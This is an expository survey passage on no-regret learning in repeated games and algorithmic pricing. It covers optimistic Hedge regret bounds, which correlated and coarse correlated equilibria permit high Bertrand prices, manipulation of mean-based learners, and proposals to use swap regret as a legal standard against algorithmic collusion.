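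*Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) presents a learner that needs only the last round's payoffs. It is a form of regret matching in which the forecast multiplies the weight of each action. With m players and N actions, its external regret is at most 96√m (2 + ln N). For two players and 100 actions, that is about 900 however long the game lasts, or 0.00009 per round after 10 million rounds, compared with Hedge's worst-case bound of 0.0014. Earlier proofs had a factor of m where this one has √m. The improvement comes from measuring changes in the square roots of the probabilities, because the squared change in the opponents' joint strategy is then at most the sum of their separate squared changes, without an extra factor of m.

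Using such a learner for the copies in the Blum–Mansour construction does not automatically give constant swap regret, because the constant bound holds only in self-play and the copies receive rescaled payoffs. In games with two actions per player, low external regret implies low swap regret, so each of these external-regret bounds also gives convergence to correlated equilibrium.

### Two players and three players

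Ha proved that even ordinary optimistic Hedge, with a small enough fixed learning rate, keeps external regret below a constant. The proof relies on a theorem that guarantees a finite number without giving its size, so how the constant depends on m and N remained unknown. In November 2026, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues showed that this dependence differs sharply between two-player games and games with more players.

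With two players, a learning rate of c/N, for a small constant c, keeps each player's external regret at order N log N, however long they play. With three players, for every fixed learning rate up to a certain constant and every large enough N, there is a game in which one player's regret reaches at least 2^(c′N), where c′ is another constant. With m players, the exponent grows in proportion to mN.

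The difference comes from how the players influence each other. In a two-player game, the second player's payoffs change only when the first player changes its strategy, and the first player does that only when its own payoffs differ between actions. The first player's forecast errors are therefore limited by the size of its own payoff differences. This limit no longer holds with a third player, because two of the players can keep causing each other to change strategy whatever the remaining one does.

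The lower bound uses two players who drive each other in a permanent cycle and a third who only watches. The observer has two groups of actions, + and −, and the advantage of + over − repeats every four rounds. In this example it has a size of 0.4:

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of + | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lead of + in the totals optimistic Hedge uses | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

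In round 1, when + is better, the observer has no preference. In round 3, when − is better, it still favors +. For example, suppose each group is a single action, − always pays 0, and η is 0.1. The observer then plays + with probability 0.50 in round 1 and 0.51 in round 3, and loses 0.004 per cycle. Playing either action in every round would break even. The observer's loss repeats every cycle, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

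The forecast does help when cycles are slow. For small oscillations, the observer's regret changes at a rate proportional to ½ − cos ω, where ω is the angle the cycle covers in one round. The rate is negative when a cycle lasts more than six rounds, so regret then falls.

The hard part is making the other two players cycle every four rounds, because a small learning rate produces only slow oscillations, with periods of at least about 1/η. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues divide the two players' actions into blocks of eight, the first of which cycles slowly. Within a block, the probabilities of opposite actions rise and fall in turn, so adding them cancels the main oscillation and leaves a weaker one at twice the speed. The payoffs of the next block depend on this faster signal. Each block halves the period, so N actions allow about N/8 halvings. Only an exponentially small learning rate is too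 slow for this method, and a learner with such a rate has high regret anyway, because it needs about (ln N)/η rounds to find the best action even when that action never changes.

The explicit constants in their proof show that this starts to matter between 100 and 200 actions. For three players and learning rates up to 0.01, the guaranteed regret in the worst game is only about 4 with 100 actions, but about 18,000 with 200. With 200 actions, for every learning rate between 0.0003 and 0.01, there is also a game in which regret grows for ever. The games are highly specialised, so the theorem does not imply that typical three-player games behave this way.

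This result is also consistent with the bound of order √m log N log T that Ha proved earlier for the same algorithm, and that Dagan, Eisen and colleagues prove again more simply. That bound uses a learning rate proportional to 1/(√m log T), which is lower for longer games. The exponential regret appears when the rate stays fixed as the game continues.

The lower bound also applies to optimistic Hedge's swap regret, which is at least as large as its external regret. It does not cover Blum–Mansour learners with optimistic copies, whose strategies follow different dynamics. The two-player upper bound does not extend to swap regret when players have three or more actions.

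Adapting the learning rate avoids the problem. In Ha and Luo (2026), *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, each player lowers its rate when it is doing much better than any fixed action would have, so that its large negative regret cannot offset the others' positive regret. External regret is then at most 5120√m ln N in self-play and remains of order √(T log N) against arbitrary opponents.

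### What the fast rates require of the players

The proofs for self-play assume that all players use the same method, usually with a common learning rate. To set that rate, the players need to know at least roughly how many players there are and, in most versions, also the number of actions and the range of payoffs. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes the need to know the range. Its learner limits each observed payoff according to the sizes seen so far, and has swap regret of order m^(3/2) N^(5/2) log T, which is √m times the earlier log T bound.

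Exact expected payoffs are a stronger requirement. A seller normally sees the price a rival posted but not the probabilities the rival drew it from. If a rival chooses between a high and a low price with equal probability in every round, its mixed strategy never changes, but the payoffs computed from its posted prices change in about half the rounds. The sum of the vₜ² then grows in proportion to T, and the inequality for optimistic Hedge gives a regret bound no better than order √T.

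Even if sellers could see each other's probabilities, the fast rates would apply to P, the average of their mixed strategies, not to D, the record of prices they post. For two players, 100 prices and 10 million rounds, Chen and Peng's bound implies that P is within about 0.0008 of satisfying the equilibrium conditions, ignoring constants. The sampling error between P and D has a larger bound, 0.0097 at 99% confidence, so most of the guaranteed gain from self-play does not carry over to the posted prices.

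## Which prices correlated equilibrium allows

If two sellers both have low swap regret, their record of posted prices is close to a correlated equilibrium. How high those prices can be depends on the pricing game, especially on how much a seller gains by slightly undercutting its rival.

### The Bertrand pricing game

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that sellers of identical products would compete by undercutting each other. In the game named after him, m sellers post prices at the same time, each choosing from the grid 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, so the number of actions N equals k. At price p, buyers want f(p) units, where f lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with the price. The cheapest seller serves all of this demand, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share it equally. Seller i has a marginal cost cᵢ, which is what it pays to supply one more unit. If it is one of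 r sellers posting the lowest price p, its payoff is

(p − cᵢ) f(p) / r.

All the other sellers earn nothing. The transaction price is the lowest posted price. The monopoly profit is the most a seller could earn with no rivals, which is the maximum of (p − c) f(p).

In the simplest case, costs are zero and demand is always 1, so a monopolist would charge 1 and earn 1. Suppose two sellers on a grid of 100 prices both post 0.80. Each earns 0.40, but either could earn 0.79 by posting 0.79.

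### Two sellers with equal costs

When both sellers have the same cost c, undercutting rules out every correlated equilibrium with high prices. Maiti and colleagues prove this for any demand curve that never rises with the price. Their argument starts with the lowest prices. Assume c is below 1 and there is some demand at c + 1/k. In a correlated equilibrium, neither seller makes sales below cost, because it could avoid the loss by charging c. Nor does a seller post c while its rival posts more, because it could earn a profit by posting c + 1/k. So a seller that receives a recommendation above c knows that its rival's price is also above c.

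Now let h be the highest price that either seller ever posts, and take a seller whose recommendation is h. If it never sells anything at h, it would do better with c + 1/k. If it does sell, it must be tied with its rival. Suppose the rival posts h with probability q, given this recommendation. Staying at h earns q(h − c)f(h)/2, while dropping one step to h − 1/k earns at least q(h − 1/k − c)f(h). The lower price is better whenever

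h − c > 2/k.

The highest price in a correlated equilibrium is therefore at most c + 2/k. Similar comparisons show that the two sellers always post the same price, so each earns at most f(c + 1/k)/k. With zero costs, constant demand and 100 prices, the only possible prices are 0.01 and 0.02, and each seller earns at most 1% of the monopoly profit.

Maiti and colleagues credit Wu (2008) with an earlier analysis for linear demand, and Jann and Schottmüller (2015) with one for continuous prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof by induction for zero costs and constant demand. The highest price can't occur in a correlated equilibrium, so the next one down becomes the highest and is ruled out the same way, until only 2/k and 1/k are left.

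With more than two sellers, the same limit applies to the transaction price, although some sellers may post higher prices and sell nothing. The share of rounds with a transaction price above c + 2/k therefore goes to zero for any number of no-swap-regret learners with equal costs.

### Unequal costs

If seller 1's cost is at least two grid steps below seller 2's cost, c₂, then seller 2 earns nothing in any correlated equilibrium. Seller 1 would rather serve the whole market at c₂ than share it at a slightly higher price, so the transaction price never exceeds c₂ and seller 2 can't make a profit.

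The transaction price can still be far below c₂. Suppose demand is constant, seller 1 has zero cost and seller 2 has a cost of 0.50. Seller 1 always posts 0.20 and seller 2 always posts 0.21. Seller 1 earns 0.20. If it raised its price to 0.21, it would tie with seller 2 and earn 0.105, and at any higher price it would earn nothing. Seller 2 sells nothing, and could only make sales at a loss. Neither can gain by changing its price, so this is a Nash equilibrium and therefore a correlated equilibrium. The same construction works for every transaction price from 0.01 to 0.50, so seller 1 could earn anything from 1% to 50% of its monopoly profit.

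Seller 2's price of 0.21 is below its own cost, but it loses nothing because it never makes a sale. Every price that sells nothing gives it the same profit, but its choice among them determines whether seller 1 has a reason to charge more. If seller 2 spread its prices evenly from 0.21 to 1, seller 1 could post 0.50 and earn about 0.32. Maiti and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain why prices well below 0.50 would then be unstable. But if seller 2's cost is 1, a transaction price of 0.80 is stable even when seller 2 spreads its prices evenly above it. Low swap regret therefore doesn't determine the price when costs differ, and in simulations the price depends on details such as the learning rates.

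### High prices in coarse correlated equilibrium

Low external regret gives much weaker protection. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that neither seller can gain by switching to one fixed price, and two sellers can meet this condition by varying their prices together. For example, two sellers with zero costs and constant demand could always post the same price x, drawn so that x exceeds q with probability B/q for every q from B up to but not including 1. The price x then equals 1 with probability B.

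A seller who switched to a fixed price q would sell whenever x was above q. It would earn q × B/q = B, whichever q it chose. A seller who follows the draw earns half the average price, and the average price is B(1 + ln(1/B)). Following is at least as good as any fixed price if

½ B(1 + ln(1/B)) ≥ B,

which holds when B is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. At B = 1/e, the average price is about 0.74 and each seller earns about 0.37.

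No coarse correlated equilibrium gives the two sellers a higher total profit when the grid is very fine. Maiti and colleagues show that, when the sellers have equal costs, any such equilibrium can be converted into one in which they charge identical prices, without changing the total profit. If each seller then earns U, the price can exceed q with probability at most U/q, because otherwise a seller would earn more by always charging q. The average price, 2U, is therefore at most U(1 + ln(1/U)), so U is at most 1/e. This agrees with their computations of the best equilibrium for grids of 10 to 100 prices, in which each seller's share of the monopoly profit approached 1/e. They found the same pattern for linear, quadratic and exponential demand. For an arbitrary demand curve, they prove only that some equilibrium gives each seller at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4%.

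A seller in this equilibrium could nearly double its earnings by using a replacement rule. If it always posted 0.01 less than the recommended price, it would serve the whole market every time and earn about 0.73 per round. No fixed price can achieve this because the price the seller must undercut keeps changing.

Coarse correlated equilibrium also allows both sellers to earn substantial profits when their costs differ. In the construction by Maiti and colleagues, the low-cost seller usually takes the whole market at a price below its rival's cost. Occasionally, both post much higher prices and the high-cost seller makes its profit. These rounds are too rare for the low-cost seller to gain by raising its price in every round.

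More sellers make high prices harder to sustain, because each gets a smaller share of the market but could still take all of it by undercutting. Repeating the calculation above for m sellers with equal costs gives a maximum of e^(1−m) for each, or m e^(1−m) in total:

| Number of sellers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total share of monopoly profit | 74% | 41% | 20% | 9% |

These figures are for constant demand, zero costs and a very fine grid. Maiti and colleagues prove a looser bound for any non-increasing demand curve. The sellers' total profit is at most

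4f(c + 1/k)/k + m(1 − c) f(c + 1/k) e^(1−m/2).

In the simplest case with 100 prices, this falls below the monopoly profit only with six or more sellers, so the table is more informative for smaller markets.

The result also depends on how sharply buyers respond to price differences. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) searched for the coarse correlated equilibria farthest from Nash equilibrium on a grid of nine prices. When the cheapest seller served all the demand, they found equilibria that included dominated prices. When the products differed and each seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price), the equilibria contained only prices near the Nash price of 0.4, although the two sellers would jointly earn the most at 0.8.

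Some conditions weaker than correlated equilibrium but stronger than coarse correlated equilibrium also keep prices low. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) studies one such condition, which applies to sellers who gradually adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoff. In the paper's discretised Bertrand game, every combination of prices that can occur in an equilibrium meeting this condition is a Nash equilibrium.

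### Smooth demand and dominated prices

Real buyers don't all switch to a seller that is one cent cheaper. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study two sellers with logit demand, a standard model in which market shares change smoothly with prices. If the sellers post p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of potential buyers is

e^(−μp₁) / (e^(−μp₁) + e^(−μp₂) + α).

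Here μ measures how sensitive buyers are to prices, and α measures the appeal of buying nothing. Both sellers have the same cost c. The competitive price p\*, at which neither gains by changing its price, satisfies

p\* = c + (1/μ)[1 + 1/(1 + αe^(μp\*))].

A common benchmark for pricing simulations uses c = 1, μ = 4 and α = e⁻⁸. With these values, p\* is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92. Competitive sellers make a profit here because some buyers stay with the more expensive seller.

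Low external regret doesn't guarantee the competitive price in this model either. Nisan and Zerah prove this for c = 0, μ = 1 and α = 0, where buyers always purchase from one of the two sellers and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers post 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the remaining one. Each earns about 2.73 per round, while a seller who switched to the best fixed price, about 26.7, would earn only 2.34, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Similar equilibria exist with arbitrarily high prices. Because the example relies on buyers never leaving the market, it doesn't show how far prices could rise when buyers have an alternative.

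A seller who posts 30 in this example would always have done better with 29. It would sell slightly more when the rival posts 3, and its profit would rise from 15 to about 21 when the rival posts 30. Nisan and Zerah call a learner domination-avoiding if it eventually stops making this kind of mistake. More precisely, an action a is δ-dominated in some round if another action b would have given a strictly higher payoff than a in all but a share δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small ε, there is some δ above zero such that, in a long enough game, it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds on average, whatever its opponents do.

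Every no-swap-regret learner has this property in a finite game. Suppose a learner plays a in at least a share s of T rounds at times when b has δ-dominated it. Look at the record up to the last of those times, and let γ be the smallest difference between two unequal payoffs in the game. The learner has played a at least sT times. In at most δT of those rounds, a did as well as b or better, and a replacement would have cost at most 1. In the others, b would have paid at least γ more. Replacing a with b would therefore have gained at least

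γ(s − δ)T − δT.

If δ is small enough compared with γs, this gain grows in proportion to T, which contradicts low swap regret. For example, with s = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.0005, the gain is about 0.0005 per round. The same argument doesn't work for low external regret, because good results in other rounds can offset the losses in rounds with a.

Hedge is also domination-avoiding, whether its learning rate is constant or falls over time, even though it guarantees only low external regret. It could not keep playing 3 and 30, because the weight on 30 would shrink relative to the weight on 29. Hedge would therefore not necessarily reach a high-price coarse equilibrium, even when one exists.

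When all players avoid dominated actions, they first stop playing any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Once those actions have almost disappeared from play, other actions may be worse than an alternative against everything that remains, so the players abandon those too, and the process repeats. Nisan and Zerah prove that the share of rounds in which anyone plays an action eliminated this way goes to zero.

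For logit demand, this process removes prices from both ends of the grid. Suppose the competitive price is again 2 and both sellers choose from 1.0, 1.1, …, 5.0. If the rival posts 5.0, a seller earns 2.50 by posting 5.0 and 2.57 by posting 4.9. If the rival posts less, 4.9 is still better, so both sellers abandon 5.0. Then 4.8 beats 4.9 against every remaining price, and the highest price keeps falling until it reaches 2.1. At the other end, 1.1 beats 1.0 because the seller loses few buyers by charging more, and the lowest price keeps rising until it reaches 2.0, leaving only 2.0 and 2.1.

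In general, if neighbouring prices are at most Δ apart, a seller does better by moving one step down from the highest remaining price h whenever

h > c + Δ/(1 − e^(−μΔ)) × [1 + 1/(1 + αe^(μh))].

For small Δ, the factor Δ/(1 − e^(−μΔ)) is close to 1/μ + Δ/2, so the condition is almost the same as h > p\*. A matching condition applies to the lowest price. Nisan and Zerah prove that all surviving prices are within 2Δ of p\*. In the benchmark, where the competitive price is 1.47, steps of 0.03 would leave only prices within 0.06 of it, far below 1.92.

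Bichler and colleagues trace this approach to Milgrom and Roberts (1991), who proved that a family of adaptive learning rules converges to the Nash equilibrium in pricing games with linear or logit demand. Those rules required sellers to observe their rivals' prices, but domination-avoiding learners don't need to.

The elimination argument does not work in the original Bertrand game. A price of 0.99 doesn't always beat 1.00, because both earn nothing if the rival posts 0.50. Sellers who shared the varying prices of the 1/e equilibrium would not be playing dominated actions. When both post 1, which happens in about 37% of rounds, each earns more than it would at any price below 0.5, and 0.99 does better than 1 only in those same rounds. Avoiding dominated actions is therefore not enough to force prices down in this game, although low swap regret is.

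Bichler and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each price with random mixtures of other prices. Posting 0.99 with probability 0.9 and 0.01 with probability 0.1 earns more on average than posting 1.00, whatever the rival does. They use this stronger kind of elimination to show that Hedge and similar algorithms, which rarely play actions with clearly lower average past payoffs, end up at or next to the Nash price.

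### What an approximate equilibrium permits

The price limits above are for exact equilibria, but learners have some swap regret after any finite number of rounds. Suppose two sellers with zero costs, constant demand and 100 possible prices both charge 0.80 in a share w of rounds and 0.01 in the rest. Either seller would earn 0.39 more in each high-price round by charging 0.79 instead, so each seller's swap regret is 0.39w per round.

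With constants omitted, the Blum–Mansour guarantee for 100 actions allows a swap regret of about 0.215 per round after 10,000 rounds, which is compatible with ties at 0.80 in 55% of rounds. After 10 million rounds, the guarantee is compatible with such ties in 1.7% of rounds.

Other patterns can keep prices much higher with the same swap regret. The undercutting proof rules out one price at a time, and the gain from undercutting at each step can be tiny. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if a seller posts a price x of at least 3/k, and its rival posts a higher price at most 1/(24k) of the time, some lower price would earn the seller at least 1/(24k²) more. With 100 prices (k = 100), this guaranteed gain is only about 0.000004, so a seller could make many such mistakes and still have little swap regret.

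In one pattern that uses this weakness, each seller draws its price independently. The price exceeds q with probability B/q for B ≤ q < 1, and equals 1 with probability B. Ignoring the grid, any price below 1 that a seller draws earns B on average, so the seller has no reason to replace it. A price of 1 sells only in ties and earns B/2 on average, so the seller could gain almost B/2 by posting slightly less. Since each seller posts 1 with probability B, its average swap regret is B²/2. The average transaction price is 2B − B².

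| Rounds | Swap regret allowed per round | Share of rounds tied at 0.80 | Average price with those ties | Average price with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.215 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.068 | 17% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 0.0215 | 5.5% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 10 million | 0.0068 | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.22 |

With independent draws, a swap regret of 0.0068 is compatible with an average price of 0.22, compared with at most 0.02 in an exact equilibrium. The average price is roughly proportional to the square root of the allowed regret, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the price takes sixteen times as many rounds. The guarantee would force this pattern's average price down to 0.10 only after about 270 million rounds, or 500 years at one price change a minute. Ordinary learners may never produce such a pattern, and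 their regret may fall much faster than the guarantee requires, but the worst-case guarantee alone does not ensure competitive prices within a realistic time.

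## Markets where only some sellers have low swap regret

When two sellers have equal costs, low swap regret keeps prices down only if both have it. But a seller controls only its own algorithm, and its rival may use Hedge, follow a fixed plan or price at random.

### A rival with only low external regret

Maiti and colleagues construct a two-seller market in which one seller has low swap regret, the other has only low external regret, and prices stay high. Demand is constant, and costs can be set to zero. Seller 1, which has low swap regret, draws its price from a heavy-tailed distribution, so high prices are uncommon but not negligible. For example, on a grid of 100 prices, its price could be at least i/100 with probability 3/i, for every i from 3 to 99. It would then post 0.06 or more half the time, 0.30 or more a tenth of the time, and 0.99 about 3% of the time. Seller 2's price is equally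 likely to be one step above seller 1's or half of it, rounded down.

Suppose seller 1 posts 0.40, so seller 2 posts 0.41 or 0.20. Seller 1's options are as follows.

| Seller 1 posts | When it sells | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 or more | Never | 0 |
| 0.41 | Ties half the time | 0.10 |
| **0.40** | **Half the time** | **0.20** |
| 0.21 to 0.39 | Half the time | At most 0.195 |
| 0.20 | Half the time, and ties otherwise | 0.15 |
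| 0.19 | Always | 0.19 |

At every price seller 1 uses, it would have to cut the price by about half to sell more often, which would cancel the gain from the extra sales. No rule for replacing its prices with others would earn it more, so seller 1 has no swap regret.

Seller 2 has no external regret if it earns at least as much as it would with any fixed price. A fixed price of i/100 can sell only when seller 1's price is at least as high, which happens with probability 3/i, so it earns at most 0.03. By following the pattern, seller 2 sells in half the rounds at about half of seller 1's price. Seller 1's price averages 0.13, so seller 2 earns 0.031 after rounding and has no external regret. The heavy tail makes this possible because every fixed price earns about the same small amount, while following the pattern lets seller 2 charge more when seller 1's price is high.

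Seller 1 earns 0.065 per round, and the average transaction price is 0.096, compared with at most 0.02 in a correlated equilibrium. On a very fine grid, the same pattern supports an average price of up to about 0.15. The published proof uses much more conservative constants, so it needs about 66,000 prices and guarantees seller 1 only about 0.01% of the monopoly profit. The main result is that this share does not shrink as the grid becomes finer.

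The result also holds when the sellers have unequal costs, whichever seller has low swap regret. By contrast, when both sellers are no-swap-regret learners, the high-cost seller earns nothing. The proof by Maiti and colleagues uses a cost gap of only about a millionth of the price range, but the pattern also works with larger gaps. If we ignore the grid, the pattern still works with a gap of 0.009 when the seller with low swap regret has the lower cost, and 0.05 when that seller has the higher cost.

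These are existence results, like the result that scheduled learners can reach any correlated equilibrium. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether, for any given no-swap-regret algorithm, some rival with low external regret could keep prices high against it.

### Two are enough when there are three or more sellers

Maiti and colleagues prove that in a market of three or more sellers with equal costs c, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to keep the transaction price at or below c + 2/k in almost all rounds.

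To see why, let h be the highest transaction price that occurs in the limit, and suppose it is above c + 2/k. Whenever the transaction price is h, both learners post h or more. If one of them posted a price above h in such a round, that price would never make a sale, and the learner would gain by replacing it with h. So both must post exactly h. Either could then gain by posting one step lower, as in the two-seller proof. Low swap regret rules out both cases, so h cannot be above c + 2/k.

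The two learners would still compete with each other whatever algorithms the other sellers ran, and even if those sellers formed a cartel. The other sellers can only push the price lower, possibly below cost. One learner is not enough because nothing stops its rivals from posting prices that never sell. In the two-seller example, seller 2 did this half the time by posting one step above seller 1.

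Low external regret protects less against high prices than low swap regret does. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves that if some sellers have low external regret, the average price cannot exceed the highest it could reach in a market with only those sellers, whatever the other sellers do. With constant demand, zero costs and a fine price grid, this limit is 0.74 for two such sellers and falls quickly as their number grows.

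A single seller with low external regret can also lower market prices if there are many sellers. Collina and colleagues start from a repeated game in which all m sellers use equilibrium strategies, which may include threats to punish price cuts. One seller then switches to a low-regret algorithm. This models a market of AI pricing agents where one seller goes back to setting prices by hand.

Suppose the switching seller earns u per round afterwards. The argument that limited prices in coarse correlated equilibrium then shows that the average transaction price is at most

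u(1 + ln(1/u)).

If the seller was the least profitable of the m, it earned at most 1/m before switching. It can't earn noticeably more afterwards, because the original strategies were an equilibrium. So u is at most about 1/m, and the average price is at most (1 + ln m)/m. This bound is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. For any seller whose profit was no higher than the median, the bound is larger by only a constant factor.

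In two cases, prices can stay high after one seller switches to no-swap-regret learning. If the most profitable seller switches, prices can stay near the monopoly level, because the others may have been threatening one another rather than that seller. Prices can also stay high if the others notice the switch and form a new equilibrium around it. Neither exception applies when two sellers are no-swap-regret learners, because the limit on prices then holds however their rivals behave.

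### Committing to a learning algorithm

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study two sellers who enter a market one after the other. The first commits to an algorithm with low external regret, which may also have low swap regret. The second then chooses how to set its prices. The products are identical, costs are zero and demand is constant.

Suppose the second seller ignores the first and draws a price uniformly from the grid in every round. The first seller's expected profit from a given price is then the same in every round, so it must choose nearly optimal prices almost all the time to keep its regret low. At price q, it sells with probability about 1 − q and earns about q(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 0.50. The first seller therefore earns about 0.25 per round, and the second, which sells when it draws a price below 0.50, earns about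 0.125. Buyers pay about 0.38 on average.

High prices also result if the second seller uses any other strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing. If it averages c per round, it must post c/2 or more in at least a share c/2 of rounds, since it could not earn that much otherwise. By always posting c/2, the first seller would have earned at least

½ × c/2 × c/2 = c²/8,

where the ½ allows for ties. Low external regret means that it earns at least almost this much. For c = 0.125, the guaranteed profit is only 0.002, far below the 0.25 in the example, but it doesn't shrink as the grid becomes finer. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for logit demand when buyers are sensitive enough to price differences.

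The second seller can do much better than uniform pricing. Suppose its price exceeds q with probability B/q for q from B to 1. Every price in this range earns the first seller about B, so if the second seller adds a tiny chance of posting 0.99, the first seller's best choice becomes 0.98. The first seller then posts 0.98 almost always, and the second sells whenever its own price is lower, earning about B ln(1/B). This profit is highest at B = 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed distributions for grids of up to 200 prices and found profits very close to these.

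In this game, the second seller cannot earn more than 1/e, even with a strategy that reacts to the first seller. If the first seller earns u, the earlier bound limits the two sellers' total profit to u(1 + ln(1/u)). The second seller therefore earns at most u ln(1/u), which never exceeds 1/e.

### An equilibrium without threats

The high prices are also stable when the sellers choose their algorithms at the same time. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that any two-player repeated game has an approximate Nash equilibrium in which one player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and the other draws its action each round from a fixed distribution. Neither player can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that reacts to past play.

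Against a rival that never reacts, the learner can do no better than play a best response in every round. The rival, in turn, can do little better than commit to the best fixed strategy. In the rounds where the learner played a given action a, low swap regret means that a was close to a best response to the rival's average behaviour in those rounds. The rival could therefore have earned about the same by using that average as a fixed mixed strategy for the whole game, if the learner broke ties in its favour. Its profit per round is a weighted average of what it earned against each of the learner's actions, so it can't be much more than the best fixed strategy earns. Deng and colleagues proved this limit in 2019.

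In the pricing game, the best fixed strategy produces an average price of 0.74. Economists such as Harrington and Calvano define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps firms from undercutting, and distinguish it from high prices that result from a failure to optimise. The outcome here fits neither description, because a seller that ignores its rival's prices can't punish a price cut, and both sellers' algorithms are close to best responses to each other.

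The second seller, however, has high regret. The first seller almost always posts 0.98, so a fixed price of 0.97 appears to earn 0.97, about 0.6 more than the second seller actually earns. But if the second seller posted 0.97 every round, the first would learn to undercut it. Regret does not include the effect of this reaction, so a seller can have high regret and still be using its most profitable strategy.

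### Manipulation

The rival in this equilibrium can't gain by changing its behaviour over time, but a rival facing Hedge or a similar learner sometimes can. In the following game, the learner chooses A, B or C, the rival chooses X or Y, and the learner's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival plays X | Rival plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| **C** | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

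The rival wants to play Y while the learner plays C. With a fixed mixed strategy, the rival can play Y at most half the time before the learner prefers B. Playing Y half the time gives the rival an average payoff of 0, and no other fixed strategy does better.

The rival can play X against Hedge for the first half of the game and Y for the second. A does best in the first half, so Hedge mostly plays A. After the switch to Y, A's total quickly falls below zero and Hedge moves to C. B now earns 1 in every round, but B lost so much in the first half that its total catches up with C's only at the very end. Hedge therefore plays C for about 45% of the game, and the rival averages about 0.9 per round.

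Hedge has almost no external regret here, because no fixed action would have earned more than about 0. Its swap regret is about 0.45 per round, because B would have earned 1 more than C in every round where Hedge played C. A no-swap-regret learner would have to switch to B for most of the second half, and the rival would lose by following its plan.

In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) compare algorithms for a learner who doesn't know the rival's payoffs. They find games where some other algorithm does at least as well as Hedge against every rival and clearly better against some. No algorithm beats a no-swap-regret algorithm in this way. They also prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms are equivalent to a rival planning against them, apart from per-round differences that vanish as the game gets longer. In some contracting problems,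 however, both sides earn more when the learner uses an algorithm that the other can manipulate.

Protection against manipulation limits how much more a rival can earn by changing its behaviour over time than by playing the best fixed strategy, but it doesn't limit prices. In the Bertrand game with constant demand and zero costs, the best fixed strategy earns 1/e, and no rival can earn more, even against a learner with only low external regret. Low swap regret therefore gives the learner no extra protection by this measure, and the learner also profits from the high prices.

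### Low swap regret as a standard of conduct

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, as a legal test of whether a seller is competing, partly because a seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and partly because the standard allows sellers to respond to the same information. For instance, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. A seller that makes the best use of its information passes the test, even if its prices move with its rivals'.

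Arunachaleswaran and colleagues object that when one seller meets this standard, a second seller has a strong incentive to raise prices. On a grid of 100 prices, the second seller would earn at most about 0.01 per round if it also had low swap regret, compared with 0.36 if it drew its prices from the best fixed distribution. The first seller also benefits from the second seller's higher prices, so it has little reason to change its algorithm or complain.

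Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reply that the second seller would fail the test. This is clearly true of the strategies above, where regret per round is about 0.6 for the seller using the best fixed distribution and about 0.37 for the one pricing uniformly. In the example based on Maiti and colleagues' construction, seller 2 would pass an external-regret test but fail a swap-regret test. It never sells at prices of 0.50 or more, because it posts them only when seller 1 is one step lower. Posting 0.02 less each time would raise its profit from 0.031 to 0.056.

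Hartline, Wang and Zhang also argue that testing only external regret would miss some high-price outcomes. They construct a market with stable demand and no private information, in which one seller uses a mean-based algorithm. Such algorithms, which include Hedge, rarely choose a price whose past total profit is clearly lower than another's. The other seller can steer the algorithm so that both sellers post prices above the equilibrium level in a constant share of rounds. Both then have vanishing external regret and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. The theorem covers one specially built market. In the basic Bertrand game, two mean-based sellers still end up at competitive prices.

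The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "manipulation." Hartline, Wang and Zhang count a strategy as manipulation only if it raises both sellers' profits above those in every correlated equilibrium while both sellers still pass a test for low swap regret. This is impossible by definition, because two sellers who pass the test must be close to a correlated equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask what a rival would choose to do if it did not have to take the test, and they find that in a two-seller market it would raise prices.

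The standard can therefore work in a two-seller market only if a regulator enforces it on both sellers. One seller's compliance is not evidence that prices are competitive, and it may make high prices more profitable for the other. With three or more sellers and equal costs, the standard works if at least two comply. If a regulator can check only some sellers, Collina and colleagues suggest including the less profitable ones. In their model, a switch to low-regret pricing by one of these sellers is certain to lower prices in a large market, while a switch by the most profitable seller may have almost no effect.

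## Simulated learners and the prices they settle on

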